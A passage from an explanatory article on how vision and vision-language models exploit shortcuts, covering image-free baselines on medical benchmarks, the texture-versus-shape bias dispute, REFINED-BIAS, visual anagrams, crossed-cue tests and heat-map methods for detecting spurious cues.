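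The 70% to 80% figure is not corrected for guessing. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them. It kept 67% of its accuracy, but only 52% after correction for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% and 77.8%, so it kept less than half even before correction. Images added 39.9 points to Gemini's score, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model scored more points without images than the images added.

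Asadi and colleagues got their most extreme result from a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the COVID-19 experiment, this shows that a model can predict many of the benchmark's answers from the text, but not that the other models relied on the text.

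Benchmarks differ greatly in how much their questions depend on the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ten sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy for seven of those sets, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Questions about | No image (%) | With image (%) | Gain (points) |
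|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12 | 89 | 77 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9 | 84 | 75 |
| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | 34 | 88 | 54 |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 31 | 67 | 36 |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| Medical cases (MedXpertQA) | 41 | 43 | 1 |

Document questions need the image because nobody can guess the total on an invoice. The tiny gain on MedXpertQA is harder to interpret, because three of Asadi and colleagues' models gained 17 to 40 points from the images in that benchmark when allowed to reason at length. Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens (word fragments), which may have stopped their models from using the images. GPT-5.5 also returned nothing for 79% of the questions asked without images, so it contributed little to the averages.

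Other recent results show that models without a usable image can fall back on common sense or on patterns in the answers. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models shown only noise averaged about 95% on questions about ordinary scenes but did much worse when the right answer went against common sense. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task whose answers had a fixed layout. Careful question writing can prevent this. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only about 1% to 9% without the image on questions designed to require it.

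### Choosing the right baseline

A model can score above the usual guessing level even when the individual questions contain no cue to the answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical language model only the text of yes-or-no questions about X-rays. It scored 91.8% on one group of questions, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the right answer to every question in that group was "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. Across all the questions about whether a finding was present, the text-only model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) was 49.4%.

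Counting the questions that at least one model can answer without the image is also misleading, because some of those answers are lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues removed such questions to create cleaner benchmarks, which cut MedXpertQA from 2,000 questions to 514. With three models and five options, independent guessing alone would remove 49% of the questions, since 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Ahmed and colleagues found that at least one of their five models was right without the image on 61% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected if all five had guessed at random.

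### From the data to the model

Even a well-measured success without the image doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. Language researchers ran into the same problem with tasks where a model must decide whether one sentence supports another. Classifiers given only the second sentence beat chance, so the data contained a shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that when researchers edited the first sentence so that the right answer changed, models trained on both sentences could change their answers to match, even though the second sentence still pointed to the old answer.

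Lotfinia and colleagues ran the equivalent test on X-rays by swapping in another patient's image and keeping the question. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" regardless of the image. Four other systems, including one that used only images, changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, but only 18% to 26% when it had the same label. These four were using the image, but not reliably. Withholding the image would not have shown this. Gemma-4-26B, one of the four, declined to say whether a finding was present when it had no X-ray.

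### Masks that give the answer away

A mask can reveal an object's outline, as in the earlier example of the blacked-out birds, and also its size or position. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compared several ways of hiding objects. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, blacking out the object lowered accuracy much less than layer masking, a method under which the network relied less on the mask's shape. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), Lan, Walter and colleagues asked vision-language models whether a particular object was in a photograph. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of objects that were there, 90% after the researchers blacked out only the object's pixels, and 74% after they covered it with a box. The box hides the outline but also some of the surroundings, so the outline may not explain the whole difference.

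Boxes can leak information too. Bissoto and colleagues used a larger box when a lesion didn't fit inside the standard one, so a model could still recognise the largest lesions, which are more likely to be melanomas, by their boxes. They also centred each box on the lesion, which revealed its position. A box of one size in one place would prevent both leaks if it were large enough to cover every lesion. Where that would hide too much of the image, a tester can train a classifier on the masks alone, drawn as black shapes on a white background. If the classifier beats chance, the masks contain information about the diagnosis.

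Sourget and colleagues found a related problem in photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc scored close to chance, with AUCs of 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a rectangle. Networks trained on the disc alone reached 0.78, but their AUC jumped to 1.0 when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only. These networks had learned to use the size of the visible area, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. This was hard to tell from the near-chance scores without the disc, although a mask that follows the disc's outline still shows its size. The AUC of the networks trained without the disc also rose when the researchers moderately enlarged the masks on the glaucoma images only.

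A model can also score near chance after the removal when the full input contains a shortcut, if that cue is split between the removed part and the rest. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with pairs of sentences, each containing a planted code word. Only the combination of the two words revealed the label, so a model that saw both sentences could get every answer right without understanding either, even though a model that saw just one could only guess.

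## Cue-conflict tests and the dispute over texture bias

Removing a cue shows how much a model's performance drops without it. To find out which of two cues a model relies on more, a tester has to make them conflict, as with the blue jay recoloured cardinal red. The best-known cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Tests on these images persuaded many researchers that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. A 2025 cue-ablation study reached a different conclusion, and researchers still disagree about how to reconcile the two.

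### How style transfer makes a conflict image

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues made their conflict images with style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016. It starts with two pictures, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, and passes both through a trained CNN. Each filter in the network gives a response at every position in the picture. For the cat, the program records these responses with their positions, which preserves the layout. For the elephant skin, it records only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over the whole picture:

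G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

where F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p. The sum discards the positions, so G describes which patterns occur together in the skin but not where they are. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses resemble the cat's and its G resembles that of the elephant skin. The result is a cat with wrinkled gray skin.

A ResNet-50 classified the close-up as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 81.4% and the ordinary cat as "tabby cat" with 71.1%. Its top answer for the combined image was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

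The researchers used the 160 objects described earlier and 48 texture images, which the same four CNNs also classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 conflict images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told people there was no right or wrong answer.

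*Shape bias* is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Here n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and n_texture is the number that match the texture's. The formula leaves out all other answers. If 20 of a network's answers match the shape, 60 match the texture and 20 match neither, its shape bias is 25%.

The table also includes the simpler tests that the researchers ran first, using the original objects and textures. All figures are percentages.

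| Viewer | Photographs | Gray | Silhouettes | Outlines | Textures alone | Shape bias on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 97 | 44 | 40 | 100 | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 100 | 99 | 49 | 28 | 100 | 31.2 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 100 | 48 | 24 | 100 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 18 | 100 | 22.1 |
| People | 99 | 98 | 75 | 87 | 90 | 95.9 |

The networks scored perfectly on photographs and textures because of how the researchers chose the pictures. On conflict images, people nearly always chose the shape, while all four networks chose the texture more often.

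Of the four networks, ResNet-50 did best on silhouettes and worst on outlines, although both kinds of image show an object's shape without its texture. The networks' trouble with unfamiliar kinds of image could explain this difference, but reliance on texture would not explain it by itself.

### Three objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues wanted to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with networks trained on satellite images, according to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of them work. Conflict images were unsuitable for this because they require everyday objects with distinctive shapes. The researchers also had three objections to the images themselves.

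They argued that the supposed texture often contains colour and local shape. In one of their examples, a boat combined with the texture of chairs still shows recognisable chair contours. Part of the problem is how Geirhos and colleagues chose texture pictures. For animals, they mostly used close-ups of skin or fur, but for man-made objects they often used pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side. A crowd of bottles fits their definition of texture because its statistics are roughly the same everywhere, but a network that answers "bottle" may be recognising the shape of a single bottle.

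Burgert and colleagues also objected that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage because a CNN combines evidence from across the image. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 models on the usual conflict images and on versions with the background texture masked out. Masking raised the models' shape bias substantially, by about as much as training on Stylized-ImageNet did. This is good evidence that the layout of the images affects the score, but the extra texture may not explain the whole difference, because masking the background also makes the object's outline easier to see.

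The last objection is that the icons showed each object's overall shape, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but they included no conflict images, so they did not measure how much the icons mattered. The icons could only have affected the human score, so they cannot explain why ResNet-50 chose the texture 78% of the time.

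### The ablation experiment

Burgert and colleagues then compared 20 people with 12 networks on 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They used the 3-by-3 shuffle to suppress global shape, the 6-by-6 shuffle to suppress local shape, the bilateral filter to suppress texture and grayscale to suppress colour. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that people and networks kept, sorted by the result for local shape.

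| Viewer | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
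| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6 | 42.3 | 89.7 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with texture removed but only 28% with local shape removed. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. People also lost the most when the finer shuffle removed local shape, but they still kept 76% of their accuracy.

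A modern training recipe raised the same ResNet-50 design from 28% to 62% when local shape was removed. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had elaborate training and kept less than a quarter of their accuracy, so modern training does not guarantee a good result.

CLIP was closest to people, and the researchers suggest this may be because it learned from captions. However, DeiT learned without captions and was only three points behind CLIP on local shape. CLIP also trained on 400 million pictures from the web, so its advantage could come from the pictures rather than the captions.

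People kept nearly all their accuracy on the 3-by-3 shuffle. Each patch was evidently large enough to show recognisable parts, so a network can match people on this test without using how an object's parts are arranged overall.

### Unequal removal and selected photographs

The claim that the networks rely more on local shape than on texture depends on comparing two alterations of unequal strength. The finer shuffle removed more of the measured shape than the filter removed of the measured texture. Kayyam objects that neither cue was fully removed, so the remaining traces could have helped the networks. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some texture remains. If the networks used it, the test underestimates how much they rely on texture.

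Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result when they matched the estimated damage, but much of the reversal may be due to their using different alterations. Even before matching, at representative settings, four of their five CNNs did worse with Gaussian blur than with grid distortion. Their ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with distortion.

Each study seems to have used a gentler alteration for the cue it found less important. One used a bilateral filter to alter texture, and the other used grid distortion to alter shape. Neither result settles whether CNNs rely more on texture or on local shape.

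Comparisons between viewers avoid this problem, and they show that the standard ResNet-50 depended unusually heavily on intact patches.

Another problem is that Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified confidently. These photographs probably contain more than enough evidence for such a network, so it can lose a cue and still classify the image correctly. This makes the networks look less dependent on every cue, and it may help ResNet-50s more than other designs. This selection does not explain why local shape mattered more than texture, since local shape also mattered more on average across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

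Geirhos and colleagues used only textures that all four networks recognised, but did not require people to recognise them too, and people recognised 90%. This may also have affected the comparison, since people may have chosen the shape in some conflict images because they did not recognise the texture.

### What small artificial images can show

Kayyam argues that texture bias is real and comes from the architecture of CNNs. Convolutional filters cover small areas, and pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, discards some information about position. To test this, Kayyam trained small networks on the striped squares and dotted circles described earlier, which they could tell apart by either shape or texture.

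When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy fell sharply because the networks classified images by texture. The networks were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam takes the texture bias to be robust because it appeared in both the conflict test and the ablation test.

This experiment shows that networks can ignore a shape that fully predicts the answer when an equally predictive texture is available. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on ImageNet. Stripes and dots are easy to tell apart in almost any small area inside the figure, while a square and a circle differ only along their edges. The networks might have learned the shape instead if the stripes had been fainter or the shapes more different. Texture also predicts the class of real objects less reliably, and an ImageNet network has to separate a thousand classes.

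The two single-cue tests were also unequal. The texture-only images were completely filled with stripes or dots, so they contained more texture than the training images. The shape-only images showed figures without their usual filling, which made them unfamiliar, and they contained no extra shape information to compensate.

Kayyam also found a preference for texture in two networks without convolution, so the results do not show that convolution is the cause. A vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a simple network with no small filters that slide across the image, both did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam's sparse CNN, which keeps fewer of its internal responses active, used shape more, but the improvement did not carry over to textured pictures of digits or clothing.

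According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, CNNs trained on images with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. After ordinary ImageNet training, though, every architecture in that study still classified by texture most of the time. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet sharply raised its shape bias without changing its architecture.

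Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but not its mechanism, so the bias returns when the data change. Park and colleagues' networks did go back to relying on texture when further training made it predictive again. This shows that a network can easily learn a new texture cue, but it doesn't show that the architecture makes texture bias unavoidable.

### Where texture ends and local shape begins

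The dispute is partly about definitions. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of small parts, such as an ear or an eye, as local shape. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Kayyam argues that researchers have mistaken sensitivity to such contours for an understanding of global shape. By that standard, a network that recognises a cat from an ear, wherever the ear appears, does not understand the cat's global shape.

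Such a network could produce both sets of results. It would do well on the 3-by-3 shuffle and the bilateral filter, which leave many ears recognisable, but fail on the 6-by-6 shuffle. For a conflict image, it might output "bottle" or "chair" because the supposed texture contains small bottles or pieces of chairs. Geirhos and colleagues would count that answer as a texture decision, while Burgert and colleagues would say the network had used local shape.

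This explanation works less well for elephant skin, which has no recognisable parts. A tester could check it by calculating shape bias separately for textures made of plain surfaces and textures made of repeated objects. Local shape would be the better explanation if the networks classified images by texture mainly when the texture contained repeated objects. If they did so just as often with elephant skin and fur, they would be relying on texture in the ordinary sense.

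### How preference and reliance can differ

Even with agreed definitions, a network can rely mainly on shape and still classify conflict images by texture. Jiang and colleagues make this point too, although their own ablation results favour texture. Similarly, the toy classifier of cardinals and blue jays followed colour in every conflict but lost no accuracy when colour was removed.

Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 5 points to "cat" and the fur contributes 3. The strongest wrong class always has 4 points.

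| Image | Points for "cat" | Points for strongest other class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 8 | 4 | Cat |
| Cat with texture removed | 5 | 4 | Cat |
| Cat with shape removed | 3 | 4 | Wrong |
| Cat's shape, elephant skin on cat and background | 5 | 6 | Elephant |
| Cat's shape, elephant skin on cat only | 5 | 4 | Cat |

The network can recognize the cat without its fur but not without its shape, so an ablation test shows more reliance on shape. In the conflict image, elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. If the cat fills half of the picture, the skin on the background doubles the texture's contribution from 3 points to 6, and the network classifies the image as "elephant". If the skin covers only the cat, "elephant" gets 3 points, and the network classifies the image as "cat" again.

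The example shows that ResNet-50's low shape bias and its large loss under shuffling can both be correct measurements, although nobody has shown that the network combines evidence in this simple way. The low shape bias describes what the network does with these conflict images, and does not show that the network depends mainly on texture in ordinary photographs.

### REFINED-BIAS

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to both the conflict images and the way researchers score them. They point out that shape bias doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that chooses the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a model that chooses them on 80% and 20%, although the second model recognises the cues ten times as often.

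Shape bias can rise when a model gets worse. Kim and colleagues tested this with quantisation, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory. As they reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell but shape bias on conflict images rose. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise if a model's ability to recognise textures declines faster than its ability to recognise shapes.

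Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but the test does not include "rabbit", the answer becomes "cat", and a conflict image with a cat's shape counts as a shape decision. With all ImageNet classes allowed, the CNNs in the study matched the shape on 4% of conflict images and the texture on 21%. With the restricted set, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted set.

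Restricting the networks to 16 answers makes the comparison with people fairer, because people in the original experiment also had only 16 choices. When comparing networks with each other, a tester could report both this score and the score on all ImageNet classes.

Kim and colleagues' objection that the cues are unequal has the most support. Some conflict images, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin, hide one of the cues almost completely. The researchers asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes in the conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have strongly preferred shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

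Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, have distinctive shapes, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have distinctive textures. Each image shows only the shape or only the texture. People agreed much more about these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

For each image, the researchers find the position of the correct class in the model's full ranking, r, and calculate the average of 1/r:

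sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

For each cue, Kim and colleagues average the reciprocal rank of the correct class over its images. If the correct class comes first, second and hundredth on three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. Accuracy would be 0.33, because second and hundredth place both count as wrong. Kim and colleagues also calculate a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity.

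By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference between shape and texture, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The researchers then compared this baseline with 31 other ResNet-50s, each trained with an additional technique. They expected four groups of techniques to increase shape preference, including training on stylised images and on images with distorted textures. REFINED-BIAS showed a significant increase for all four groups, while the conflict images showed one for only two.

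The results differed most for adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to fool it. Shape preference increased greatly when measured with the conflict images, but REFINED-BIAS found no significant change. Its separate scores showed that adversarial training did not increase sensitivity to either cue. Techniques that mix images or mask parts of them increased sensitivity to both. Among the ResNet-50s, those more sensitive to shape or texture also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

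These comparisons are less conclusive than they look. Kim and colleagues judge the two benchmarks partly by whether their results match expectations about each training technique, and those expectations could be wrong. Two of the groups contained only three networks, so a missing effect there is hard to interpret.

REFINED-BIAS measures how well each cue suffices for recognition. It does not measure which cue a model follows when two disagree, because no image contains conflicting cues. The toy bird classifier would get a perfect score for both colour and shape, and so appear to have no preference, although it always follows colour in a conflict. The scores also compare different classes, so a model might do better on strawberry textures than on hourglass shapes because it is better at recognising strawberries.

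### Visual anagrams

None of these tests shows clearly whether a model can use the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues tested this with *visual anagrams*, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches in different arrangements. One might show a wolf and the other an elephant. Because both contain the same patches, a model cannot tell them apart by counting patches with fur or skin.

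The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, their program estimated how to make one arrangement look more like a wolf and the other more like an elephant, then combined the two changes. They made 72 pairs from nine animal categories.

A model's Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which it recognises both pictures. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that based its answer only on the collection of patches would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero.

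| Model | How it was trained | Configural Shape Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs, using small patches only | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images paired with text | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images paired with text | 77.8 |

The low score for BagNet-33 is a useful control. Rearranging the patches creates new patterns where they meet, and a model might have recognised the animals from these alone. BagNets can detect such patterns, but they scored little better than chance.

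The two versions of ViT-B/16 have similar ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%), but the SigLIP version recognised more than three times as many pairs. Training can therefore greatly affect how well a transformer uses the arrangement of parts. DINOv2 did well without training on any text, so captions are not essential. The comparison does not show whether the same training would help a CNN as much.

Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2 did it. The score fell sharply when they let each patch in a middle layer exchange information only with its close neighbours, but barely changed when they blocked the neighbours and left the distant patches. The model evidently needed to compare distant parts of the picture.

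Shape bias correlated only moderately with the anagram score (0.64 across 86 models). Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can therefore become less likely to follow texture without becoming much better at using global shape. How much a model used the object rather than the background correlated more strongly with the anagram score (0.76) than with shape bias (0.32).

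A low anagram score can have other causes. The pictures look like paintings in black on a gray background, and a network trained on ImageNet photographs may have trouble with any picture in that style. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned from web images, which probably included many more paintings. The score also magnifies differences between models because a model must get both pictures in a pair right. A model that recognises 40% of the individual pictures would get about 16% of the pairs right if its errors were independent, while one that recognises 88% would get about 77%. Testing the models on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals would help show how much of the gap comes from the arrangement of the parts and how much from the style.

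## How cue ablation compares with other ways of finding shortcuts

Cue ablation and cue-conflict images both require the tester to suspect a particular cue beforehand, and the altered pictures often look unlike anything in the training data. Other methods avoid one or both of these problems, but most leave a question that the tester can answer only with an ablation.

### Crossing the cue with the label

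A crossed-cue test set contains every combination of cue and label, including those that were rare in training. Waterbirds, a standard example, consists of cut-out waterbirds and landbirds on either water or land backgrounds, which gives four groups. In the training images, most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land.

Testers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group of images the model handles worst, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose 95% of the test images have the usual background and a model gets 98% of them right. Its overall accuracy will be about 95% even if it gets only 40% of the others right.

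Wang and Lu give results for both crossing and ablation on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. UrbanCars is a set of composite car pictures with two planted cues, the scene behind the car and an object beside it.

| Test images | Waterbirds (%) | UrbanCars (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with label | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Cue agreed with label, but is now removed | 93.0 | 90.7 |
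| Worst group, cue present | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Worst group, cue removed | 85.7 | 63.8 |

On Waterbirds, removing a helpful background lowered accuracy by only 5 points, which looks like mild reliance. Accuracy on the worst group was 22 points lower than on images with helpful backgrounds, so crossing backgrounds with labels gives a better idea of the harm a misleading background can do. But a group can be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 points when the background was removed, which suggests that the background caused much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

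Making one cue at a time conflict with the label can miss a shortcut, just as removing one cue at a time can. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 with standard training scored 98.5% on UrbanCars images like those in its training set. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background conflicted with the label, by 10.1 points when only the object did, and by 61.4 points when both did, which is more than three times the sum of the separate drops. Its worst-group accuracy was 20.0%, compared with 47.7% in Wang and Lu's experiments. Those experiments included a transformer, and Wang and Lu chose the version of each model that did best on the worst group of their validation images, so worst-group scores from different papers are hard to compare.

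Composite pictures also have unnatural edges. The ImageNet-9 background test, from *Noise or Signal* (2020), compares two sets of composites. One puts each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and the other uses a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy is the *background gap*. Both sets have cut-and-paste edges, so the edges cannot easily explain the gap. A model trained on random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher on the random-background test than a model trained on the original pictures. Given only backgrounds, the model trained on random backgrounds scored 15%, while guessing among the nine classes would give 11%.

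### Robots that follow the camera angle

Some cues, such as viewpoint, can be changed but not removed, because every photograph is taken from somewhere. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) used crossing to study viewpoint in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements.

They trained the models in a simulator on two tasks that involved bowls in different places. Each task had its own camera angle, so a model could tell which task to do without using the instruction. They then paired each instruction with the other task's camera angle and recorded how often the robot succeeded and how often it went for the bowl that matched the camera angle instead.

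| Model | Success, training pairs (%) | Success, crossed pairs (%) | Followed camera angle, crossed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 | 4 | 45 |
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |

π0 and SmolVLA had similar success rates on the crossed pairs, but π0 almost always did the wrong task and SmolVLA never did, so SmolVLA's failures must have another explanation. A low score on crossed images is therefore not enough to establish a shortcut. The tester also needs to check whether the errors follow the cue, which is impossible in a two-class test because there is only one wrong answer.

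The models learned from the same demonstrations, so the training data alone did not determine which ones used the shortcut. The strength of the cue mattered too. On a real robot, SmolVLA-V1 followed a misleading cup colour in 17.5% of crossed trials. When a towel in the background had also been paired with one of the tasks in training, it followed the cues in every trial. Each condition used one trained copy of the model, with 20 trials per combination.

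### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map scores each pixel by its influence on the model's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. This requires access to the model's internals, but the tester doesn't need to suspect a cue in advance. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on the horse photographs by using heat maps.

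A heat map can show where a cue is but not which property of that region matters. Suppose the brightest area covers a cardinal's breast. The network may be using the red, the texture of the feathers or the curve of the outline, which all involve the same pixels. Converting the photograph to grayscale or smoothing the feathers would help separate these possibilities.

Even the location that a heat map highlights can be misleading. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some models on images in which a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background marked one class. They checked which models used these cues by adding the cue to clean images and counting how often the prediction changed to the marked class. They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the heat maps with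 an ideal map that highlighted only the cue.

On dog photographs with a tag, gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for a model that did not, so anyone looking at the maps would have suspected both. On X-rays of hands, the model that used the shortcut scored higher, but only by a small margin (0.65 versus 0.56). None of the heat map types tested reliably revealed the blurred background.

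Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw heat maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, the median was still 3 with heat maps, and was 2 only with a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance.

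*Hide and Seek* (2026) assigns influence to named concepts instead of pixels. As a planted shortcut became more common in the training data, the influence assigned to the real concepts fell, and so did accuracy on images without the shortcut. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. A drop in this influence can warn a tester that a model is relying too little on the real concepts, but the tester still has to find out what the model uses instead.

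### Better explanations without better behaviour

Explanation-guided training teaches a model to produce better heat maps. If the maps accurately showed what the model relied on, this training might also remove its shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* tested the method on its clothing pictures, in which an added patch, background or tint matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

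Two of the training methods acted on the heat map. One penalised influence outside the garment, and the other pushed the map to match the garment's outline. Used alongside the usual training on labels, they increased the share of the map's influence that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but improved accuracy on images with a random telltale by at most 1.6 points.

Another method left the heat map alone and added training images that showed only the garment. This improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though the heat maps improved less. It worked best against patches and backgrounds because isolating the garment removes them completely. A tint also covers the garment, so it remained in the new images.

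The heat maps could become less accurate as the model improved. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, adding garment-only images made the ResNet18 rely more on the garment and do better when the background was random. But all six kinds of heat map became worse at predicting which pixels would affect the answer if altered. A map that covers the right object is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcut, particularly if its training rewarded such maps. It is harder for a model to pass an ablation test while still using a shortcut, because the test measures the model's answers.

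### Reading a cue from internal states

Probes need access to a model's internal activations and images labeled for the cue. A successful probe shows that the model encodes the cue, but *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) found that this encoding can reveal very little about how the model uses the cue.

Researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, then measured how accurately the patient's age could be predicted from each network's activations. In one training set, patients with and without fluid had similar ages. In another, those with fluid were about 11 years older on average. The researchers compared networks from both sets whose activations predicted age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for networks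 trained on the balanced set, and by 47% for those trained on the biased one.

Nobody can remove a patient's age from an X-ray, so Brown and colleagues changed how strongly the networks encoded it. They gave each network a second output that predicted age and used it during training to strengthen or weaken the encoding. If unfairness falls as the encoding weakens, the network has probably been using age as a shortcut. They found a strong relationship of this kind with the biased training set and none with the balanced one.

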